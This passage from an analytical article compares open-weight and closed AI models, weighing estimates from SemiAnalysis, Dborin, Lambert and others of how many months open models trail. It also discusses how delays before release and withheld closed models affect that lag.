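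In Interconnects, Lambert gives reasons why the shortage may matter less than it seems. Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve, so they can use more of their chips for training. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. Catching up also takes fewer resources than inventing the next method. But closed developers can use new methods too, especially those their rivals publish.

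### Whether the gap is closing

The research firm SemiAnalysis expects open-weight models to catch up faster with each generation. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the firm divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to overtake the first leading closed model of each. In the reasoning era, they took 8.5 months to overtake o1-preview. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The firm concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

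Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and the result depends on the choice of models and tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to overtake GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the firm's tests. The firm's 8.5 months for o1-preview is also about twice Raschka's figure of 130 days, which is the time between the releases of o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. On the firm's tests, R1 was still 12 points short at release, and the gap closed only with an updated version four months later. Cloutier and colleagues also caution that although Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, they still prefer Fable for daily work.

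In mid-2026, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended the Intelligence Index trend in a straight line and found that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026, but Dborin didn't believe the result. The same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no change over time. The lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks. On December 3, Raschka's analysis put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

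Dborin's results support Lambert's account of training environments, because the lag shrank most in the field where developers had the most practice material. They also show how open-weight and closed models' scores can converge on an index that weights coding heavily, without open-weight models catching up in general.

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag differed in July 2026. Lambert thought it had cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5, and that people should now take the possibility of a Chinese lead more seriously. thezvi put it at least four months behind, with six as the best guess, and added that more progress now happens each month than before. If so, the gap in ability grows even when the lag in months stays the same.

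### Unreleased closed models

All of these estimates compare public releases, but developers finish models before they release them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. To compare when the models were ready, one has to add the closed developer's delay to the lag and subtract the open-weight developer's:

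lag between finished models = public lag + closed delay − open-weight delay

If a closed model is released 114 days after training ends and an open-weight model 30 days after, a public lag of 64 days would mean a lag of 148 days between the finished models. These delays are illustrative, since developers rarely say when they finished training. Safety testing may make the delay longer for closed models, in which case the public lag understates the gap between the developers.

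Some closed models never become public. Epoch AI notes that leading developers may hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that it can only rate models with enough public results. The lag between public models therefore underestimates how long a government has between seeing an ability in a closed laboratory and that ability becoming downloadable. This makes no difference to a company choosing between models it can use today.
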